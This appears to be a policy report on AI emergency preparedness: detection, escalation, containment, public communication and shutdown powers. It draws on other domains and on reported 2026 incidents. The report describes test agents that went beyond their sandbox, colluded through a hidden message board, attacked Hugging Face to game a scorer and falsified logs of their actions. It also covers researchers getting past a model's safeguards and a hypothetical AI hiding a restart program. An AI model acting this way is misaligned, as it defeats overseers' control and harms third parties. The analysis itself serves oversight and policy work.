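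The way countries count deaths also matters. A country with good laboratories records more of its Covid-19 deaths, so it can look worse than a country that misses them. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, which the virus hit hardest. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, researchers corrected for both. They estimated how the death rate 300 days after a country's first case changed with a score 10% higher on the index, allowing for differences in income:

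| Deaths counted | Ratio of death rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for missing data | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Also adjusted for age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths. After both corrections, a 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths. But the interval reaches 1.00, so the true effect could be zero.

Even that may not be due to preparation. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal trend, in 59 countries. This measure avoids most reporting problems. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the relationship was weaker and in most years no longer statistically significant.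 Countries with high scores are usually richer and better governed, which probably saves lives in any epidemic.

Jang and colleagues used the index's 2021 edition, so their study is an imperfect test of how well the 2019 scores predicted outcomes. They found that early detection was linked to fewer deaths, even after allowing for economic development. This fits South Korea's experience and gives some support to spending on detection. None of these studies compares planning with improvisation directly, because the index measures a country's general abilities and every country improvised to some extent.

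### How a list of scenarios decides what gets built

Britain mistakenly relied on a single scenario, but a longer list can be just as misleading. Twelve of the fifteen American planning scenarios from the 2000s concerned terrorism. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and pandemic influenza. Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the national list of abilities towards terrorism and away from other threats.

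For example, a device that helped in all twelve attacks would be useful in 80% of the scenarios, while equipment that helped in all three natural disasters would be useful in only 20%. The device would look four times as valuable, even though hurricanes strike the United States almost every year and most of the attacks might never happen.

Bank stress tests have had a similar problem. Regulators use them to estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would survive. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested the bank, but the test might still have missed the danger, because that year's harshest scenario assumed that interest rates would fall.

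### Where preparation seems to have worked

Stress tests have a good record overall. In 2009 US regulators tested the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion together. Regulators then made such tests routine, and when the pandemic shut down much of the economy in 2020, none of the largest banks failed. The tests probably helped, because banks with more capital can absorb larger losses. It is hard to know how much they helped, since the government also spent trillions of dollars supporting the households and companies that owed the banks money.

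The repairs for the "millennium bug" are more disputed. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Supporters say this work averted a disaster. Critics point out that countries such as Italy did much less and also had few problems, although those countries may have depended less on computers or benefited from software that others had fixed.

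The danger was real for some systems. A hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward, watch a program fail, repair it and test it again. The evidence that particular repairs worked is therefore strong, but the evidence that the whole programme was worth its cost is much weaker.

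Asteroid defence has the firmest evidence, at least for its equipment. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The warning system has also been used in a real case. Astronomers had agreed to issue a formal notice if an asteroid of a certain size had more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and they did so in January 2025 when the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that level. The estimate rose to about 3% before further observations brought it close to zero.

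This if-then commitment worked as intended, but astronomers had big advantages over anyone writing one for AI. They agree on the physics, more observations quickly settle most disputes about the odds, and an asteroid doesn't react to attempts to deflect it. AI planners can copy part of the approach by testing equipment before they need it and agreeing in advance on who issues a warning. But one successful trial wouldn't prove that a method would work against a system that adapts.

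### Why voters don't reward preparation

When preparation succeeds, the public sees what it cost but not the damage it prevented. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared US spending on natural disasters with county results in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not on preparedness before one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

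If both findings are right, politicians who want to be re-elected have an incentive to spend too little on preparation and to spend generously after a disaster. The study is about floods and storms in one country, and it compares places where spending differed for many reasons, so its figures and findings don't apply directly to AI. But the incentive is probably at least as strong for AI, because voters can remember the last hurricane but have never seen an AI catastrophe. The incentive may also help explain why officials left several of the recommendations from Cygnus and Alice unfinished. Ministers gained little by completing them, and few people outside government knew they existed.

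### Who writes the rules after a disaster?

A disaster can reverse these incentives within days. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a major AI crisis could make possible international rules that governments will not accept now, provided they have prepared. The British research institute compares three crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** It hit all the major economies at once, regulators understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Lasting rules followed, including automatic extra requirements for the banks whose failure would do the most damage.
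- **WannaCry.** In May 2017 this malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reformed its response to cyber emergencies, but few international rules followed, because no international body had the job of making them.
- **Covid-19.** Official figures put the deaths at more than 7 million, but governments argued about the virus's origin, competed for vaccines and created little lasting machinery for the next global emergency.

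Chatham House infers from these three cases that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules when the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to do the work. Three cases, which the researchers chose for their variety, cannot prove this, but the pattern is discouraging for AI. Early in a loss of control, governments might not agree on the cause, and one might well suspect another of an attack.

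Chatham House therefore wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis. Each agreement would have fixed core obligations and other parts that could be added or removed to suit the emergency, and existing bodies would enforce it. Chatham House's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to cut the use of HFCs, which are chemicals used in refrigeration. American negotiators had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to sign. The example shows that a draft can save time once the politics change, but it is weaker evidence about disasters because governments reached the Kigali agreement through years of negotiation, not after an emergency.

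Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are also privately planning in advance for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it runs exercises on many scenarios and does not treat any of them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment.

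Much of this planning consists of educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model's release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies. None of them wants a broad crackdown. Some Democrats in Congress have gone further and proposed a pause in advanced AI development or a ban on superintelligence.

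Governments that have no draft of their own will probably start from someone else's, such as an AI company's. This can be reasonable, since the companies know more about their systems than anyone else and some of their proposals would restrict them considerably. But a company also has an interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals, or that let it keep building. Officials also have interests that can shape rules written in a hurry. For example, the Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that law enforcement agencies had wanted for years.

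Publishing a draft law before any disaster would give opponents time to examine it, though these interests would remain. Legislators could ask who would gain from each clause, add an expiry date to the strongest powers and reject the parts they disliked. They would have far less time for this in the week after a blackout.

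## What would an AI emergency plan contain?

An AI emergency plan should cover detection, escalation, choosing a lead body, containment, public communication, contact with other states, and recovery. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of researchers' proposals for these stages, although it was far less serious than the emergencies the proposals are meant for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

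OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents on isolated virtual computers and switched off some safeguards so the test would show their full abilities. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

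The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had done so through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. Many gained nothing from the attack because they already had the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

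| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken over a shared software service. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it |
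| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents soon regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an AI agent system has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
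| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report. METR did not examine how the company detected or responded to the incident, so most public information about how OpenAI handled it comes from the company itself.

### Detection: who is watching, and for what?

A plan must specify which warning signs matter and who should look for them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., July 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs or on which abilities could lead to a loss of control. It also found that detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and a set of criteria for it, and that governments track large computing resources.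 The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception.

An older American proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on getting information from the companies. It suggests that officials interview researchers at the top three to five developers about once a month. It also recommends government inspectors inside the companies, as at nuclear plants, and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency.

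People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem in May, in June and on 5 July, but the company did not stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. A resident inspector might have heard about the message board in May. A monthly interview could easily have missed the final stage, because the agents broke into Hugging Face only three days after regaining internet access.

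OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it is easier to design an alarm for an incident after studying it. METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded, on a small scale, in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A plan should therefore include at least one source of evidence that the AI system cannot edit.

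### Escalation: when does a fault become an emergency?

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Wasil and colleagues feared that a junior official would receive a warning and not know whom to tell, or that a senior official would not understand why it mattered. Something similar happened inside OpenAI, where the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although other staff had seen it weeks earlier.

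OpenAI is now writing triggers based on severity, which will cover attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised cooperation between agents. It is also specifying who may pause a test, isolate a system or notify an affected company. Governments need similar rules for deciding when an incident concerns other countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, first published in April, propose eight criteria, which an official would work through in order:

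1. **Cause.** Did AI help cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude it, as they may exclude military uses?
3. **Immediate danger.** Did an AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's parameters, or did the developer lose control? If so, officials escalate at once, without waiting for proof of harm.
4. **Pattern.** Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
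5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach at least the fourth of five levels of severity?
6. **Spread.** Would containing it require several countries to work together?
7. **Permanence.** Has it done irreversible damage in one country that affects others?
8. **Near miss.** Did it narrowly avoid disaster in a way that exposes a weakness elsewhere?

The official then escalates the case for international coordination, issues an alert so that others can prepare, or discards it. When the team tried the criteria on ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI played an obvious part, and less well for harm that builds up over millions of small interactions, such as psychological harm from chatbots. This was only a preliminary test, because it covered ten cases and the team was applying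 its own criteria.

The team also found that under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, companies mostly have to report an incident only after it has caused harm. That could be too late when a developer sees a model do something dangerous but cannot see the consequences. The third criterion avoids this problem, but the Hugging Face case shows that its wording is ambiguous. OpenAI's agents were acting outside its control, yet the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing. If that counts as a loss of control, the incident required international escalation; otherwise, it might have led only to an alert. Governments should settle such questions before an emergency.

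### Who takes charge?

A plan can put one body in charge of every AI emergency or choose a different one for each type. Wasil and colleagues proposed a single American office, modelled on the White House's pandemic office, to forecast dangerous AI abilities, write plans and alert the president. They also wanted regular drills and a written division of duties among agencies, since officials might have only days to respond. According to Gruetzemacher, an October 2025 RAND outline by Boudreaux and colleagues also focuses on the institutions a response would need.

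In July 2026 authority was divided between companies. OpenAI could stop its tests, but for several days it did not know that they had led to an attack on Hugging Face, which knew about the attack but could control only its own systems. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The companies realized that the tests and the attack were linked three days later, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face reported finding an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

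If a government agency with contacts at both companies had matched their evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before agents took control of one of its own research clusters. That would have been too late for Hugging Face. To protect it, the agency would have needed a report of the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, and enough expertise to see a danger that OpenAI's responders had missed.

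A new reporting law might not produce such a report. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require companies to report certain events only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This attack began in a structured test. An exemption for harmless laboratory results makes sense, but it should end when a system escapes.

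### Containment: how much to switch off?

Wasil and colleagues recommend that in the first 48 hours of a loss of control, the government halt development of the dangerous system, secure its parameters and call together AI and national security experts. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, but warn that these may fail if a system gains substantial resources before anyone detects it.

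Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes. The mildest affects at most one data centre, and the developer may be able to manage it alone. In the second, authorities shut down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots. The most drastic extends to power and industrial production. He suggests setting the threshold for each class at roughly the damage the containment itself would do.

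This is a sensible guard against overreaction, but officials should compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the damage they expect if they do nothing. If they wait until the system has already done as much damage as a national blackout would, it may have spread too far for a blackout to stop it.

The Hugging Face incident belongs in the mildest class, but containment was still slow. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported four days later that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. All of these models ran on computers OpenAI controlled.

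The case also supports Gruetzemacher's advice to remove a threat before relaxing containment. When OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July, it erased the message board, but agents created another within about a day of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained high-level access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check for such remnants. He would also design automatic cut-offs so that a fault in the mechanism leaves the system disconnected.

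### What to tell the public

Neither the ten recommendations by Wasil and colleagues nor the steps in Gruetzemacher's framework include public communication. Officials would have to choose between speaking early, when they might be wrong, and waiting while other potential victims remained unprotected.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI admitted its involvement within about a day of discovering it, but published its full technical report only on 26 August, 36 days later. Fortune (2026) reported that in the meantime AI executives demanded details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for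 ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

A plan could reduce this conflict by separating warnings from explanations. Organisations at risk need to know quickly what to check or disconnect, and a full account of the cause can follow when investigators have one. OpenAI did something like this on 6 July, when it told a software supplier about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited.

Loss of control creates another difficulty because the AI may be able to read the news. Gruetzemacher imagines a hidden program that monitors the news and restarts the AI after reports that the authorities are relaxing containment. Officials might therefore have to keep the timing of a reconnection secret from the public, which would be hard and would damage trust.

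### Whom to call abroad

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a country could contain a widely distributed AI system only by cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Wasil and colleagues recommended unofficial talks about AI risks, agreed limits on dangerous AI abilities and a channel for urgent messages between governments. Chatham House proposes that governments also draft agreements before a crisis.

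The hardest choice is whether to contact a rival before knowing who is responsible. In RAND's Los Angeles game, the advisers who suspected China and those who suspected a rogue AI wanted opposite things from Beijing. A government could avoid this problem with a prepared message, in which it describes the technical signs of the attack and asks whether the other country has seen them, without accusing anyone. The message would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

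Mengesha and colleagues suggest that allies start by sharing their disaster scenarios. These describe possible threats and contain no secret intelligence, so governments could exchange them without the usual obstacles.

### Recovering and finding out what went wrong

Recovery begins with deciding what to reconnect and when. Gruetzemacher would judge it by more than speed, so a country that restored its power grid but left emergency powers in a few hands, or could no longer change course, would not have recovered well.

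Somebody also has to investigate, and in July 2026 the investigators needed OpenAI's consent. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand full transcripts. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that while drafting and editing it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

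The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would ask which training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so a shorter one could establish the basic facts first. An official body with a legal right to the evidence would not have to worry about whether the developer would invite it back.

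### Working out what a government needs

Ministers cannot tell from a list of stages which people, equipment and powers to pay for. Mengesha and colleagues criticise RAND's work on loss of control, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2025 work on AI security incidents and the paper by Wasil and colleagues for each examining only one class of crisis. This criticism is unfair to Wasil and colleagues, who examined a loss of control, the theft of a model and an AI-designed biological weapon. But a government that adopted every proposal for every scenario would soon run out of money.

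Their alternative is capability-based planning, which defence planners already use. A capability here is an action paired with a target, such as containing a model's deployment, which means stopping people and software from using it. The method has three steps:

1. **Vary the scenarios.** For loss of control, planners ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. If several scenarios fit the same combination of answers, they take the more severe.
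2. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, or "gates". Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government deploy it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They then use three-point scales to rate how much it would help and how much harm its use would do.
3. **Apply a decision rule.** The planners count the scenarios in which each capability meets the government's chosen standard.

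The pilot compared five such rules:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does not cause severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does not cause severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly and the response would fail without it |
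| Worst case | It meets the "no substitute" rule in an existential scenario |

Suppose that in one scenario, cutting off a model's users would end the crisis, nothing else would, and businesses that rely on the model would suffer significant but not severe harm. The capability to cut off users would pass every rule except "do no harm" and, unless the scenario was existential, "worst case". A government that refused to harm bystanders would therefore give it a lower priority than one that would accept any reasonable harm to end the crisis.

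In the pilot, coordination ranked highest under most rules, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries almost always near the top. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios and containing deployment led with 32%. This is plausible, since coordination can help in almost any emergency but will rarely end one by itself.

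Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, and loss of control was also among the hardest classes to improvise for. In the pilot, the estimated gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Much of the difference is probably due to governments already having public health and cybersecurity agencies.

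The evidence for this is very thin. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and relied on its own judgement instead of a panel of outside experts. Only seven scenarios were existential. The figure of 12 out of 13 may also partly reflect the definition of "necessary", which includes capabilities that other essential measures depend on, so almost any capability can qualify in a response with many linked steps.

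Mengesha and colleagues say their specific rankings are tentative. Their suggestion that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing" goes further than the pilot can support. In July 2026, for example, the ability to match two companies' evidence would have been useful on its own. The method is more valuable than its first results, and a larger panel could test whether coordination still ranks first. Even a larger panel, though, would only show governments which capabilities to have ready, not when to use them.

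### If control cannot be regained

Even if officials could not regain control, they would seldom know it, so they would have good reason to try containment. Gruetzemacher notes that containment might delay the worst outcome even if it did not stop the system. Governments could also keep networks disconnected indefinitely and replace the computers connected to them, but he thinks they would be unlikely to accept this unless the damage was already close to existential.

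Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public or in the hands of a hostile state, so for these cases Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention, including much stronger security at AI companies.

For the rest, Gruetzemacher wants experts to list the conditions people would need to regain control, and engineers to protect each one. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive authorisation from a system under human control. The protections are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system could not get around. He admits it is unclear which organisation could manage such a large project.

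Gruetzemacher also hopes these defences would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. That assumes the system would have something to gain by waiting. He acknowledges that a system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take large risks.

### Which actions should the plan fix in advance?

The case for automatic action is strongest when a false alarm would do little harm and a delay could do a lot. Pausing an internal test is a good example. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff examined an alert and let the test continue, whereas an automatic rule would have paused it until somebody understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI is now building a system that will end a test if staff do not respond to an alert quickly. A government could likewise automatically call the lead official, preserve evidence and warn possible victims without being certain of the cause.

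Shutting down a national network or power grid is different, because a false alarm would itself be a disaster. A plan should specify who makes that decision, what evidence they need and who takes over if they are unavailable. Gruetzemacher agrees that the most drastic measures need very reliable verification and the highest political authority. But he suggests there may need to be a protocol for shutting infrastructure down by default if nobody can reach the people who control it.

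This would prevent paralysis, but an ordinary communications failure, or an enemy who cut the right cables, could then black out the country. Naming deputies in different places, each with the authority to give the order, would address most of the same danger and still leave the decision to a person.

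## Should officials have the power to shut AI systems down?

A plan can name the official who would order a shutdown, but that official also needs the legal power to give the order. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off all users worldwide.

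### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both ran on the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

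The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic has a stake in the results of these tests, but the government has published no evidence to contradict them and gave no details of the danger in its letter.

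The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models. So the order may have improved safety, even if the original danger was small.

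The legal basis for the shutdown was weaker than its speed might suggest. The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a single company to get a licence for an export without giving public notice. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, people who use an AI model over the internet receive only its answers, not its parameters or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. One of the provisions it cited also concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, not foreigners in general.

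The department could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. It could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Both arguments would be new. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

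The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority for the order at least plausible. His main criticism is that the order was "standardless", because no law specified how dangerous a model had to be, what evidence officials needed or how a company could show that it had fixed the problem. He concludes that Congress must set standards and a process before the government can switch frontier models on and off. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly argues that officials use blunt tools because they lack a trusted way to assess a model and proportionate remedies.

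### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July that would create a shutdown power for emergencies. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
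- It offers the system to others, for instance through a website or a programming interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

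1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

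The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from restricting certain users to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and its operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check its compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the secretary would report to Congress.

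A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the law's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. If a company earned $500 million a year from its AI system, the larger fine would be about fifteen times its average daily revenue from that system. The fine would be a weaker deterrent for a company that earned many times more, though the secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

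The fourth kind of incident is much broader than loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because it includes cases where the operator can easily regain control. A customer-service agent that ignored its instructions to pursue another goal could qualify even if an employee stopped it within a minute. The bill relies on the proportionality requirement to prevent an extreme response to a small fault.

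The bill may also cover too little. If "such technology" in the revenue test means a particular model, a new model would not be covered until the year after it earned $500 million. The government acted against Fable 5 when it was three days old. The secretary could correct this, because the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions of the companies and systems it covers.

### The incident that prompted the bill

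Lieu and Moran introduced their AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Their press release, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), presents the kill switch as a power over systems that could cause catastrophic harm. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the break-in, because it began in a structured test, which the bill excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

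A government lawyer could answer the first point by arguing that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The second point is harder to answer. Developers usually have their most capable models in-house before they sell them, so a law that applies only once a model is released would miss some of the systems most likely to surprise their makers.

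Even if the bill had applied, its reporting deadline would have been too late to help. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and could have waited until 4 August to report it, six days after it shut down the last version of the models involved. A shutdown order would also have added little by then, because OpenAI was already stopping the tests. In July, the government lacked information more than it lacked the power to compel. In June, it mainly lacked that power, since officials knew about the Amazon report and the company refused to withdraw its model.

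At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He would be well placed to do that, because his party will control the House and has elected him to its fourth-highest post there. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that he also plans to release a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. Lieu wants Congress to set broad principles and leave the details to agencies, because detailed statutory requirements might soon need revising.

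### Making the government go to court first

Anthropic has asked for its own version of a shutdown power. In June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter, it published a framework that would let the government block or delay the deployment of models that posed catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). Four months later, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would give the government a much narrower power than the framework.

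Under the draft, the danger must be foreseeable and imminent. It must exceed California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

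Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. That is a serious imbalance, because a judge needs to weigh both harms to decide whether an order is justified.

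Hashim also argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under present law, since it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk. He sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on overriding state laws, calling it "not precise enough". The company has an obvious interest in a high threshold, but its experience in June is also a fair reason to want a judge involved.

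| | Order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | No published standard | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent risk of catastrophic harm |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal court |
| When a court is involved | If somebody sues | After the order, if the company asks | Before the order |
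| Can officials act before any harm? | Yes | Yes, if the system resists shutdown, hides something or pursues an unintended goal | Yes, if harm is imminent |

The AI Kill Switch Act allows emergency action only after an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic's draft requires a prediction of danger, which is harder to prove but could cover a model that has caused no incidents so far. For example, if evaluators found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the Act would give the secretary no emergency power. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could take the case to court, but it would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

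### Britain's different problem

The British government has been more sceptical. In September 2026 it answered proposals for a shutdown power by saying it "cannot simply turn AI off". In October it tabled a clause on AI for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

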